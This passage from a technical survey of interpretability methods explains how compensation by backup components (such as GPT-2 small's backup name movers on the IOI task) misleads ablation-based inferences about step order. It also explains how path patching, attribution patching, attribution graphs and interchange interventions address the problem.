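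Holding every other component fixed measures only a direct effect, so this choice of W would not work for the duplicate token heads. For those heads, W has to let the later heads change in response.

### Objections to the definition

The freedom to choose W has drawn the most criticism, because almost anything can become a cause if an analyst may hold other variables at any convenient values. Suppose an answer appears when components A and B are both active, or when C is active. On one prompt, A and C are active but B is not, so C produces the answer and A's output goes unused. An early version of the definition allowed the analyst to switch B on and C off. The answer then depends on A, so A counted as a cause.

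Halpern responded by allowing W to take only the values it had in the actual run. With B off and C on, removing A changes nothing, so A is no longer a cause. Strobel and colleagues adopt this version because it avoids known problems with preemption and spurious causes. Its drawback is that, in cases of overdetermination, it treats each OR input as only part of a joint cause. Many people find it more natural to count each input as a cause by itself, as earlier versions did. Some later definitions restore that result by defining a cause as a necessary element of a set that is sufficient for the outcome.

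This reply doesn't settle every dispute. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) argues that the two main theories in this tradition violate a constraint derived from the ordinary meaning of "preemption" and "overdetermination". Halpern and Pearl proposed to judge definitions by their intuitive appeal and how well they handle examples. *What caused what?* (2017) points out that people's causal judgements also reflect what they consider normal or morally right, which makes those judgements a doubtful guide to systems such as neural networks. The case for applying the definition to backup heads is stronger if it rests on what the definition measures, which is whether a component made a difference given what the other components actually did.

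The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. If the model of the bottle records who threw but not whose stone hit, late preemption looks exactly like overdetermination. Researchers have an advantage with neural networks, because they know every connection and can intervene on any of them. But they still have to choose a level of detail. Name mover 10.0 and the backup heads 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10 are all in the same attention layer, so an experimenter who treats that layer as a single variable can't distinguish the name mover from the backup heads.

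### Uses in neural networks

Formal work applying the definition to neural networks has often looked for causes among the inputs. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) describes a tool that finds minimal sets of pixels sufficient to reproduce an image classification. Strobel and colleagues search for the input features that caused a prediction, such as an applicant's income in a credit decision. In their experiments, 68.7% of the cases had more than one minimal cause, so a search that stops at the first one will often give an incomplete explanation.

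Searching a language model's internal components exhaustively is impractical because the number of possible combinations of X and W grows exponentially with the number of components. Strobel and colleagues' method handled up to 28 variables within three minutes per case, whereas GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Checking a proposed path is much easier, because the experimenter already has a candidate for X and only needs to choose which other components to hold at their original values.

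## How compensation breaks the argument from ablation to step order

In the argument from ablation, researchers remove each proposed step, check that the behaviour fails, and order the steps by layer number. This gives a plausible order for the early steps of IOI but fails for the last one. Wang and colleagues found that the model does almost as well without the three name movers, so by this argument it would hardly need to copy the name.

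The argument relies on four premises:

1. If the model uses a step, removing that step damages the behaviour.
2. If removing component A changes component B, then B uses A's result.
3. The damaged model computes the answer in the same way as the intact one.
4. Each step happens in one place in the network.

Compensation can make any of these false, and each failure leads to different mistakes about the order of steps.

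### A small model with a backup

An invented model shows the mistakes in numbers. Its task is to double the number *n* in the prompt, and it has three components:

- A, in layer 2, reads *n* from the prompt and writes *a* = *n*.
- A′, in layer 5, also reads *n*, and writes whatever A has left out: *a′* = *n* − *a*.
- B, in layer 7, doubles the sum of what the other two wrote: *b* = 2(*a* + *a′*).

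The output is *b*. With *n* = 3, the model behaves as follows:

| Run | *a* | *a′* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| A removed | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| A′ removed | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| B removed | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A and A′ removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the intact run, the true order is A, then B, and A′ contributes nothing. The mistakes derived from this model are inferences about what an experimenter would conclude, not measurements. Evidence from real models is attributed to the study that produced it.

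### Real steps that look unused

Removing A leaves the output at 6, so an experimenter who assumes that every used step is necessary would drop A from the explanation. Removing A′ alone also changes nothing, so A′ would be dropped too. Only removing B changes the output, so the explanation would include the step that doubles the number but no step that fetches it.

The MLP layers of GPT-2 small give a similar result on IOI. When Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time, the model still did the task well unless the missing layer was the first. When they removed all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The single-layer tests alone would therefore suggest that none of the later layers matters. The researchers left the role of these layers for future work, so it isn't clear whether the layers compensate for one another or small amounts of damage add up.

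### Links that appear and links that vanish

In the intact small model, B doubles the number that A supplies. When the experimenter removes A, A′ rises from 0 to 3 and B stays at 6. If we assume that a later component uses A's result only if it changes when A is removed, we wrongly conclude that A′ uses the result and B doesn't. A′ does respond to A, but A's result affects only how much A′ adds, and the number it adds comes from the prompt.

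The backup name movers produce the same false link. At least some of them copy "Mary" directly from the earlier text, and heads 9.0 and 9.7 run too early to read the name movers' output. But the backups' contributions rise when the name movers are removed, which could suggest a further step that builds on the name movers' answer.

Unlike the backup heads, negative name mover 10.7 responds to the name that the name movers have copied, so inferring use from change is correct in its case. But after the ablation, head 10.7 and the backup heads all shift towards the right name, so neither the presence of a change nor its sign shows which later heads were using the name movers' answer.

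Links can also vanish, as the link from A to B did. After McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 in Chinchilla, layer 20 contributed more and the other attention layers hardly changed. One explanation is that these other layers don't use what layer 18 writes. The researchers point out that layer 20 may instead have replaced the features that layer 18 would have provided. Layers after 20 could then depend on those features and still show no change. (Layer 19 runs too early to receive them from layer 20.) McGrath and colleagues say that distinguishing the two explanations would take experiments with several ablations at once.

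### A different route after the damage

The number reaches B through A in the intact small model and through A′ in the damaged one. No component has changed its rule, since *a′* = *n* − *a* holds in both runs, but different components produce the answer.

Ahmad and colleagues found that most of the later directions they tested respond to an important component at a fixed rate, with or without an ablation. In one sense, this supports the premise that the damaged model works like the intact one, because nothing has to switch on. But a sequential circuit explanation specifies which components carry the answer, and these can change while every rate stays the same. In each of their four larger models, Ahmad and colleagues followed a neuron that opposed the right verdict in the intact model. As they weakened and then reversed the core's signal, the neuron came to support that verdict. In Gemma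 2, its contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9, although the strongest doses went well past full reversal and outside the normal range of activations.

A similar problem could arise on IOI. After removing the name movers, Wang and colleagues found S-inhibition heads among those that directly raised Mary's lead. The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, so their output can't have changed when the name movers in layers 9 and 10 were removed. Someone who studied only the damaged model might still conclude that the S-inhibition heads take part in the copying.

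Rushing and Nanda also raise the more general concern that an ablation can put a model into an internal state that no input would produce. Training did not prepare the model for such states, so its behaviour there may be erratic and be weak evidence of how it works on real text.

#### Steps that seem to happen too late

In the damaged small model, the number first enters the residual stream in layer 5 instead of layer 2. Suppose an unrelated step takes place in layer 4. An experimenter who worked out the order from the damaged model would conclude that this step happens before the model fetches the number, although in the intact model it happens afterward. The backup heads suggest a similar shift on IOI, since six of the eight are in layers 10 and 11, while the name movers are in layers 9 and 10.

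An experimenter can place a step too late even without looking inside the damaged model. Suppose that in a variant of the small model, A writes only 2 of the 3 and A′ adds the missing 1. Removing A still doesn't change the output, because A′ then writes all 3. Removing A′ lowers the output to 4, because A runs earlier and can't respond. Ablation therefore places the step in layer 5, although layer 2 supplied two thirds of the number. Only later components can make up for a removed one, so when several layers share a step, ablation will tend to place it in the last of them.

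#### Results that depend on the order of removal

ACDC finds different parts of an OR gate depending on the order in which it tests the edges. A search that discards whole components one at a time would have the same problem with a dormant backup. If such a search works forwards through the original version of the small model, it discards A first, because the output stays at 6 without it. A′ is now essential, so the search keeps it and returns the circuit A′, B. If the search works backwards from the output, it keeps B, discards A′ and returns the circuit A, B.

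The two circuits are the same size and both give the right output, but only the circuit A, B describes the intact run. This is an inference from the small model, and it is unknown how often the order of removal changes the circuits researchers find in language models.

### Steps in more than one place

Ordering steps by layer number makes sense only if each step has one location. Otherwise, an experimenter can mistake two parallel routes for a single chain. Suppose A and A′ each write 1.5, regardless of what the other does, and a competing wrong answer has a score of 4. In the intact model, the correct answer scores 6 and wins. Removing either component lowers its score to 3, so the model gives the wrong answer. A and A′ do the same step in parallel, but A, A′ and B all look necessary, and their layer numbers suggest a chain of three steps. The experimenter could notice the mistake by removing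 A and seeing that A′ doesn't change. But in the original model, A′ is a backup and does change when A is removed, so the same check would wrongly support the chain.

There is also evidence from unmodified models that a result can appear in several places. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that require chaining facts. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, for example, one would first identify France and then Paris. France is a bridge entity, an intermediate answer that the question doesn't mention. If a model solves such questions one fact at a time, each bridge entity should appear in an earlier layer than the answer that depends on it.

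The researchers copied internal states from one run into another prompt and checked which entities the model then named. On 275 questions with four links that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, they could read the final answer at the last token from layer 4.2 on average. This was earlier than they could read the first bridge entity, which was readable from layer 5.6 at the subject's token and from layer 19.4 at the last token. The answer did not come first on questions with two links, which earlier studies had mostly used. Being able to read an answer from a layer doesn't mean that the model uses it there, and readings from such early layers are noisy. The result counts against a strict order of one fact per stage, but it doesn't establish what order the model follows instead.

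#### Deleting and swapping whole layers

If each step had a single location, deleting a layer should break every behaviour that has a step in that layer. Researchers first tried deleting layers in image-recognition networks with residual connections, in which each layer adds to a running stream, as in a transformer. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) summarises the best-known study, by Veit and colleagues (2016), as finding that such networks behave like ensembles of shallower paths, so removing one block hurts little. The 2026 paper compares block removal in a vision model with random disturbances of the same size. It concludes that the compensation depends on what the removed block had computed, so later layers are not simply insensitive to disturbances of that size.

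In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and, in separate runs, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They report that the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy on a million tokens of The Pile. That range evidently excludes the first layer, where both interventions were catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia, but not in GPT-2. In the middle layers, swaps did less harm than deletions, which the researchers take as evidence that some operations give much the same result in either order.

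Lad and colleagues nevertheless propose a coarser sequence. In their account, the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next ones build features of the text. Later layers turn these features into predictions, and the last ones sharpen those predictions. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between these stages as fuzzy and the evidence as tentative.

More recent work confirms that models often keep working after a deletion, but also shows that the damage is hard to interpret. In *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) skipped each layer except the first and last, one at a time, and counted how often the top prediction changed. Averaged over the skipped layers, it changed on about 13% of tokens in OLMo-2 7B and 27% in OLMo-2 1B at the latest stage of training they examined.

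In the much smaller Pythia-160M, the figure rose from 29% to 37% during training, but the skipped layers were also making larger changes to the stream by then. When Tao and colleagues compared disturbances of equal relative size, the later layers' response had become slightly weaker, so the rise doesn't show that later layers had come to depend more on each skipped layer. The damage from skipping a layer reflects both how much the layer writes and how the rest of the model responds. Tao and colleagues say that their results don't identify circuits or targeted compensation.

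*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) separates two questions that are easy to confuse in such studies. Copying one layer's weights into another layer's position tests whether the first can do the second's job, while exchanging the two layers tests whether their order matters. In GPT-2 Medium, 98 of the 276 possible pairs passed a loose test of replacement, in which the model's predictions had to change little, but none of these pairs included the first or last layer. In Qwen3-8B, the two tests gave different answers about which layers were safest to remove, and the choices based on exchange did several times less damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, the choices based on each test did about equally well. A layer's replaceability is therefore poor evidence about whether it has to run before another.

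Some reordered models do better than the original. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* reports that running layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B twice raised its accuracy on a set of exam questions, while skipping or repeating blocks that spanned layer 6 made accuracy collapse. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) found that several different sequences of skipped and repeated layers can work for a single input, many of them shorter than the normal pass. These results show that the layers can support other sequences, but they don't show which computations produce the answer in the standard sequence, which is the only one the model normally runs.

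Models can tolerate only so much reordering of their layers, at least when they aren't language models. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) tested models that make predictions from tables of data, using 60 datasets. Shuffling all the layers lowered accuracy from 0.806 to 0.650, and reversing them lowered it to 0.682. Both changes are much harsher than swapping two neighbouring layers, so the results don't contradict the studies of language models.

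#### What layer experiments imply about sequence

The results make it unsafe to assume that each step has one location, but they are weak evidence that there is no sequence. In the IOI circuit, for example, swapping layers 8 and 9 of GPT-2 small would put S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10 after name movers 9.6 and 9.9. But S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 would still come before all the name movers, and name mover 10.0 would still come after all the S-inhibition heads. The model might therefore still work after the swap even if the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads. This prediction is based on the layer numbers, and the swapping studies did not test it. Those studies also average over ordinary text, where many tokens may not require a long chain of steps.

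Csordás and colleagues tested for sequential computation more directly, by checking whether harder problems use later layers. They skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B and measured the effect on later layers' computations at subsequent tokens. From this they calculated a depth score, which is higher when the later layers matter more. If the model solved problems one step at a time, problems with more steps should score higher. But the score didn't rise with the number of linked facts in a question or with the difficulty of a mathematics problem.

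They conclude that the model doesn't build up an answer from intermediate results in successive layers. The evidence fits that conclusion but is limited. Each level of difficulty had only 20 examples, and an average over layers could miss a short chain in a few heads. The other layers can also compensate when one is skipped, so the score may understate how much they normally depend on it. In contrast, models that the researchers trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps.

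### What partial repair protects

Rushing and Nanda explain why ablation still finds many of the right components. To find a circuit, a researcher only has to decide whether each component belongs in it, not measure the exact size of its effect. Repair is usually partial, and a few components matter far more than the rest. Suppose four heads have direct effects of 3, 1, 0.03 and 0.01, and the model restores 70% of each loss. Ablating them one at a time would lower the output by 0.9, 0.3, 0.009 and 0.003. With a cutoff of 0.1, the researcher selects the same two heads as without repair.

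The defence is weaker when repair is uneven. A head with a direct effect of 0.3 and 80% repair would show an effect of 0.06 and miss the cutoff, while a less important head with a direct effect of 0.2 and 30% repair would show 0.14 and pass. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that researchers may misjudge such borderline components. They also note that on narrow tasks, repair can fully offset the ablation, or more than offset it.

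Model size can also affect whether enough damage remains to detect. Going by the IOI results of Gupta and colleagues, an ablation study would probably find the retrieval heads in the largest Pythia models but miss them in the smallest.

When compensation is only partial, ablation can correctly identify an important component and still mislead about the order of steps, as a last change to the small model shows. Suppose A′ makes up only two thirds of what A leaves out. Removing A now lowers the output from 6 to 4, so ablation correctly identifies A as important. But A′ still rises from 0 to 2, which suggests a link from A to A′ that plays no part in producing the intact answer. The loss of 2 out of 6 also suggests that A supplies a third of what B uses, when in the intact run A supplies all of it.

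Ablations can support a list of the components involved as long as removing each one still leaves some damage. A claim about their order also requires knowing where the later component got its input in the intact run, and an ablation changes that input.

Even large ablation effects don't establish the order of steps. When the IOI circuit runs on its own, removing either the duplicate token heads or the S-inhibition heads eliminates most of the logit difference. This is good evidence that both classes matter to the circuit. But the losses could be just as large if the name movers needed a separate signal from each class and the S-inhibition heads never read the duplicate token heads' output.

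## Tests that alter one route and hold the others fixed

The ablation results for IOI fit two arrangements. The S-inhibition heads may use what the duplicate token heads wrote, or the name movers may depend on a separate signal from each of these two classes of heads. To tell these arrangements apart, an experimenter has to change what one component sends to another and leave everything else unchanged.

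An invented model with three components shows why. D detects the repeated name, S writes a signal about it, and N produces the answer. In the chain version, D writes 1, S copies D's value, and N outputs S's value. In the fork version, D and S each get a 1 from the prompt, and N multiplies the two values.

| Change | Output of the chain | Output of the fork |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| D removed | 0 | 0 |
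| S removed | 0 | 0 |
| N removed | 0 | 0 |
| Only what D sends to S set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only what D sends to N set to 0 | 1 | 0 |

The three ablations give identical results for both versions. Only the last two rows distinguish them.

### The path patching algorithm

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to make this kind of change in a real model. *The Same But Different* (2024) calls path patching the most standard technique in mechanistic interpretability.

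The experimenter chooses a sender A, which is an attention head, and a receiver B. The receiver is either one input of a later head (its query, key or value) or the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. In the IOI experiments, the clean prompt is the usual sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names. The method takes four runs:

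1. Run the corrupted prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run the clean prompt and store every head's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again with A's output set to its corrupted value and all other heads frozen at their clean outputs. Record the value that B takes.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with B set to the recorded value, and let the model recompute everything after B.

The effect of the route from A to B is how much the logit difference changes between run 2 and run 4. In run 3, the heads between A and B are frozen, so they can't pass on the change in A's output. In run 4, A has its clean output again, so nothing it sends elsewhere affects the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

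Their version freezes only attention heads, so the MLP layers between A and B still respond in run 3. A "direct" route can therefore pass through those layers, and an MLP layer that normally erases part of A's output can stop doing so. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) define the effect of one component on another more strictly, with everything between the two, including the MLP layers, held at its clean value.

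### The chain in IOI

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits. They tested each head as a sender and made those with a large effect the receivers for the next round.

| Receiver | Senders with a large effect |
|---|---|
| Logits | 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (for "Mary"); 10.7 and 11.10 (against) |
| Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads, at the second "John" | Two duplicate token heads and two induction heads |
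| Keys of the induction heads, at the token after the first "John" | 2.2 and 4.11 |

In the first round, the researchers found the name movers and the negative name movers, and in the second they found the four S-inhibition heads. When they changed what all four S-inhibition heads sent to the name movers' queries, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" to the first "John". In the third round they found the heads that register the repeated name, and in the fourth they found the previous token heads that the induction heads depend on.

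The third round distinguishes the chain from the fork. Changing only the route from the duplicate token heads to the S-inhibition heads had an effect, so the S-inhibition heads must use the duplicate token heads' output. The result also establishes the direction of the link, since information can't travel from later layers to earlier ones. Three separate ablations would show that each class of head matters, but not how the classes are linked.

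Path patching can also separate routes whose effects an ablation would add together. The duplicate token heads help the model reach the right answer through the S-inhibition heads' values, but they appear to have the opposite effect through the same heads' keys. Three other heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, help through the keys.

The method identifies which heads matter along a route, but not what they do. Wang and colleagues worked out the heads' functions from other evidence, such as where each head attends and which tokens it promotes.

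In their tracing, Wang and colleagues concentrated on the name movers' queries, partly because "Mary" comes early in the sentence and the keys at that position probably contain little information about the task. That reasoning doesn't cover the keys at the second "John", where the duplicate token heads write. These heads might therefore also influence the name movers directly, which would add a route to the chain without replacing it.

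### Testing a whole path

Each round tests a single link, so finding two consecutive links doesn't show that the same information passes through both. The S-inhibition heads could receive one piece of information from the duplicate token heads and send a different one to the name movers.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to complete paths from the prompt to the output. Take a model with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. The output is

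G(*x*) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

The prompt *x* appears four times, once for each path through the model. The researchers give each path its own copy of the input:

*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀

In a two-layer model, researchers can give each of the four paths from input to output its own copy of the prompt. To test whether the second layer uses the first layer's result, they replace only the copy that reaches the second layer through the first. To test a proposed explanation, which lists the paths that matter, they give the original prompt to those paths and a different prompt to all the others, then measure how much the model's behaviour changes.

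They applied this to induction in a small model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. In the standard account, a previous token head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it. An induction head in the second layer then finds where the current token appeared earlier and copies the token that followed it. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", the model predicts "athan".

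This account explained 28% of the effect of the model's two induction heads when the researchers kept the clean prompt on only the paths it includes. (On this scale, 0% means the explanation does no better than the claim that the induction heads don't matter.) Allowing the induction heads to read the same tokens through other first-layer heads raised the figure to 49%. Matching up to three recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55%. Finally, adding paths for a different behaviour, in which one of the induction heads repeats words that tend to recur whatever came before them, raised it to 74%.

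The two steps of the standard account occur in this model in the standard order, but they explain less than a third of what these heads do. Ablating the previous token head and the induction heads wouldn't have revealed how much the two steps leave unexplained.

### What freezing removes and what it leaves

Freezing stops other components from responding to the change. In the small doubling model, ablating A leaves the output at 6 because the backup A′ takes over. If the experimenter instead changes only what A sends to B and holds A′ at 0, its value in the intact run, the output falls to 0. The test therefore finds the route that the intact model used.

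This doesn't help when the second component was already active. Suppose A and A′ both write 3 regardless of each other, and B doubles the larger of the two values. Setting what A sends to 0 now gives:

- Backup: 2 × (0 + 0) = 0
- OR gate: 2 × max(0, 3) = 6

In the OR gate, freezing A′ holds it at 3, which is enough to produce the answer. The route from A therefore seems unused, although A was supplying the number as much as A′ was. Denoising would detect this route, as it detects any input to an OR gate.

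Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate the same limit with a majority vote among identical voters. Any list of paths that includes a majority of the voters gets a perfect score, because those votes decide the outcome. A perfect score therefore means that the listed paths are sufficient, but the model may also use others.

Freezing also keeps a later component's erasing output in place when the early component is ablated. In the earlier example of +*x* and −0.7*x*, a frozen test measures the early component's full contribution of *x*, while an ablation without freezing measures only the net 0.3*x*. If the later component had cancelled everything, the frozen test would still measure *x*, even though the early component never influences the answer. A large effect in a frozen test therefore needs a second check for erasure.

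The protection also ends at the receiver, B, because the model recomputes everything after B in run 4, and components there can compensate for the change. When Wang and colleagues altered the name movers' queries, for example, head 10.7 could suppress the right name less, so the measured drop in the logit difference may understate the link's effect. The shift in the name movers' own attention is better evidence that the link exists, because no later head can alter it. This problem doesn't arise for routes that end at the logits.

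### Freezing the normalisation factor

An experimenter can freeze every head and MLP layer and still measure some repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head and froze all the later components except the final normalisation factor. The model recovered a significant part of the logit difference compared with a run in which they froze that factor too.

The path patching algorithm of Wang and colleagues recomputes the normalisation, so its results for routes to the logits include some of this repair.

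The same thing can happen earlier in the model, because each attention and MLP layer normalises its own input. Changing what A sends can alter the size of the stream that B reads, and so the scale of all the other information B receives. B's output might then change even if B doesn't use A's result. Freezing the normalisation factor at B's input prevents this. The test then ignores an influence that A has in the intact model, but a change of scale doesn't count as one step using another's result in a sequential explanation.

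### Estimating effects with gradients

Patching every component or route separately is slow. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each would need its own run. They studied attribution patching, a faster approximation that Neel Nanda described in 2022. It estimates the effect of patching a component *n* as

(*n*(corrupted) − *n*(clean)) · ∂L/∂*n*

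Here L is the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference, and ∂L/∂*n* is its gradient in the clean run, the rate at which L changes for very small changes in *n*. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give an estimate for every component at once.

The method can also estimate the effect of the route from A to B, by multiplying the change in what A writes to the stream by how sensitive the behaviour is to that part of the stream as B reads it. The first quantity depends only on A and the second only on B, so the experimenter can compute each once per component and combine them for every pair.

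The estimate assumes that the model's response is linear between the clean value and the corrupted one. Kramár and colleagues found two common situations in which this assumption makes the estimate miss important components, and their corrected method, AtP\*, includes a fix for each.

#### Attention that is already saturated

Softmax turns a head's scores into attention weights, and when one weight is close to 1, small changes in the scores barely alter it. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the first token's score is 6 higher than the second's on the clean prompt and 2 lower on the corrupted one. The first token's attention weight is 0.998 on the clean prompt and 0.119 with the corrupted query, a fall of 0.88. Attribution patching would multiply the slope at the clean value, about 0.0025, by the 8-point change in score and predict a fall of 0.02, underestimating the effect by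 a factor of more than 40.

AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key, and uses gradients only for the computation after that. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model. This matters for step order because one component often controls a later one by changing where the later one attends, as the S-inhibition heads do.

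#### Effects that nearly cancel

The other problem resembles self-repair in that it can hide a component's effect. Suppose patching a component directly lowers the output by 1.00 and later layers restore 0.90, so the true total effect is −0.10. If the gradient overestimates the later layers' response by a tenth, at 0.99, the estimated total is −0.01, which is ten times too small.

The correction, called GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. This is equivalent to freezing the layer at its clean output. AtP\* then averages the absolute values of the estimates. If a single layer in a 24-layer model produced all the compensation in this example, blocking it would give an estimate of 1.00, and the average would rise from 0.01 to about 0.05. That is enough to move the component up the list for closer testing, but it doesn't accurately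 measure the effect.

Kramár and colleagues examined three important neurons in Pythia-12B on a prompt about cities and countries. Ordinary attribution patching had ranked all three far too low, and GradDrop recovered them. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect if later components were compensating. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain why attribution patching missed it. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation varied from one prompt to another.

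#### What the corrections can't find

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to shortlist components and then patching each one. This removes components that the estimates wrongly ranked high, but it does not recover those wrongly ranked low. To check for these, the researchers patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate how large a missed effect could still be.

Even a perfect estimate would be zero for a fully repaired component, because the method approximates ordinary activation patching, in which later components can respond. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge the problem and think GradDrop partly offsets it. A perfectly dormant backup has no gradient to detect.

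### Attribution graphs

Another approach measures influences in the intact run without patching anything. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method, developed at Anthropic, and applies it to an 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, which maps the influences that led to one output on one prompt.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first train a substitute for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive at any moment, and many have a recognisable meaning. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. A replacement model uses these features instead of the original MLP layers. The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the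 original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original's prediction was wrong or very confident.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers bring the replacement closer to the original. They freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The outputs then match exactly. With everything else frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones. The link from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

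A(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) · *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*(*s*) is how active the source was on this prompt and *w*(*s* → *t*) is the strength of the connection between them.

In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes first to features that promote the word's first letter, then to features that promote "DAG".

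Because nothing is missing from the run, no component compensates. A dormant backup is inactive and doesn't appear in the graph. Two active partners in an OR gate both appear, which is an advantage over noising. For example, if a feature needs an input of 2 to become active and receives 3 from each of two sources, the graph contains both links, although either source would have been enough.

#### What the graphs leave out

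The error terms have no incoming links, so a path traced back to one stops there. They make the outputs match but don't explain the part of the computation they stand for.

Freezing the attention weights also removes any explanation of why a head attended where it did. In the acronym example, "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention. On IOI, a graph of this kind would omit the central step in the chain, the link from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, though it could include the movement of "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

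The features can also hide the order of steps. One feature can write to many later layers, so the graph may show several successive MLP operations as a single link. This makes the graph easier to read but less informative about how many steps the original model took. The researchers also prune the graphs to keep them manageable, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth.

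The replacement model may produce the same outputs as the original but compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change features in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They report that the results generally match the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. If later components can respond during such a check, compensation can again affect the results.

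Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for openly released models and described the graphs as a partial account of a model's steps. The *circuit-tracer* library includes tools for building a graph and for changing features to test it.

### Is a frozen model an unnatural state?

Critics can object that freezing, like ablation, puts the model into a state that no prompt would produce. When an experimenter changes the name movers' output but holds the backup heads at their original values, the backup heads behave as though the name had already been copied when it hasn't.

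Part of the reply is that the experimenter is trying to explain the original run. Freezing keeps the components at the values they had in that run, whereas the backups' response to an ablation did not happen in it. Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause holds other variables at their actual values for the same reason.

The choice of replacement value also matters. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues argue that values taken from a prompt very similar to the original keep the model closer to its normal states than zeros or random noise do. In their test, GPT-2 small completed prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-" with a number 88% of the time. Adding noise to the number as seen by all the attention heads reduced this to 27%, but giving the heads a different number left it at 88%. The noise had evidently destroyed the information that a number was there, while the swap changed only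 which number it was. The researchers concede that without knowing the true mechanism, they can't prove which method describes it better.

How much the objection matters depends on the receiver. For a route straight to the logits, with the normalisation factor frozen, the model only adds up the components' contributions, so changing one can't affect the others, however unusual the combination. Attention heads and MLP layers do more than add their inputs, and an odd mixture of clean and corrupted inputs could make them do something they wouldn't do on real text. The objection therefore applies more to the links into the name movers and S-inhibition heads than to the finding that the name movers write the answer.

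## Tests that replace an intermediate result with a different one

Path patching can show that the name movers depend on the output of the S-inhibition heads, but not what information that output carries. An experimenter can test this by replacing the information with different information and predicting the model's new answer. Far fewer kinds of damage could make the model answer "John" with equal confidence than could make it stop answering "Mary".

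### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*) is activation patching from a donor prompt into a base prompt, where the two prompts differ in the result that the step supposedly produces. The proposed explanation then has to predict a particular new output.

In the small doubling model, A reads the number *n* and B doubles it, so *n* = 3 gives 6. Suppose the experimenter replaces A's 3 with the 5 it writes when *n* = 5. If B uses A's result, the output should be 10. What happens depends on the second component, A′:

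| What A′ does | Output with A removed | Output with A's 3 replaced by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes *n* only if A writes nothing | 6 | 10 |
| Writes *n* minus whatever A wrote | 6 | 6 |
| Always writes *n*, and B ignores A | 6 | 6 |
| Always writes *n*, and B adds the two values | 3 | 8 |

In the first row, removing A activates the backup, but replacing A's value doesn't, because A still writes something. The output of 10 shows that B used the replacement number. In the last row, two routes supply different numbers, and the output of 8 falls between the 6 and the 10 that they would give separately. An ablation would also have lowered the output, but the swap shows which number each route supplies.

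An output that stays the same is harder to interpret. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, gives the usual interpretation that the relevant information was somewhere else. That is true in the third row but not in the second, where A′ writes −2, which cancels the change. Holding A′ at its original value distinguishes the two cases, because the output then becomes 10 in the second row and stays at 6 in the third.

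### Position and token signals in IOI

Wang and colleagues used swaps to find out how the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers away from "John". They distinguished two possible signals, a token signal that identifies the name to avoid and a position signal that identifies the place in the sentence to avoid, whatever name is there.

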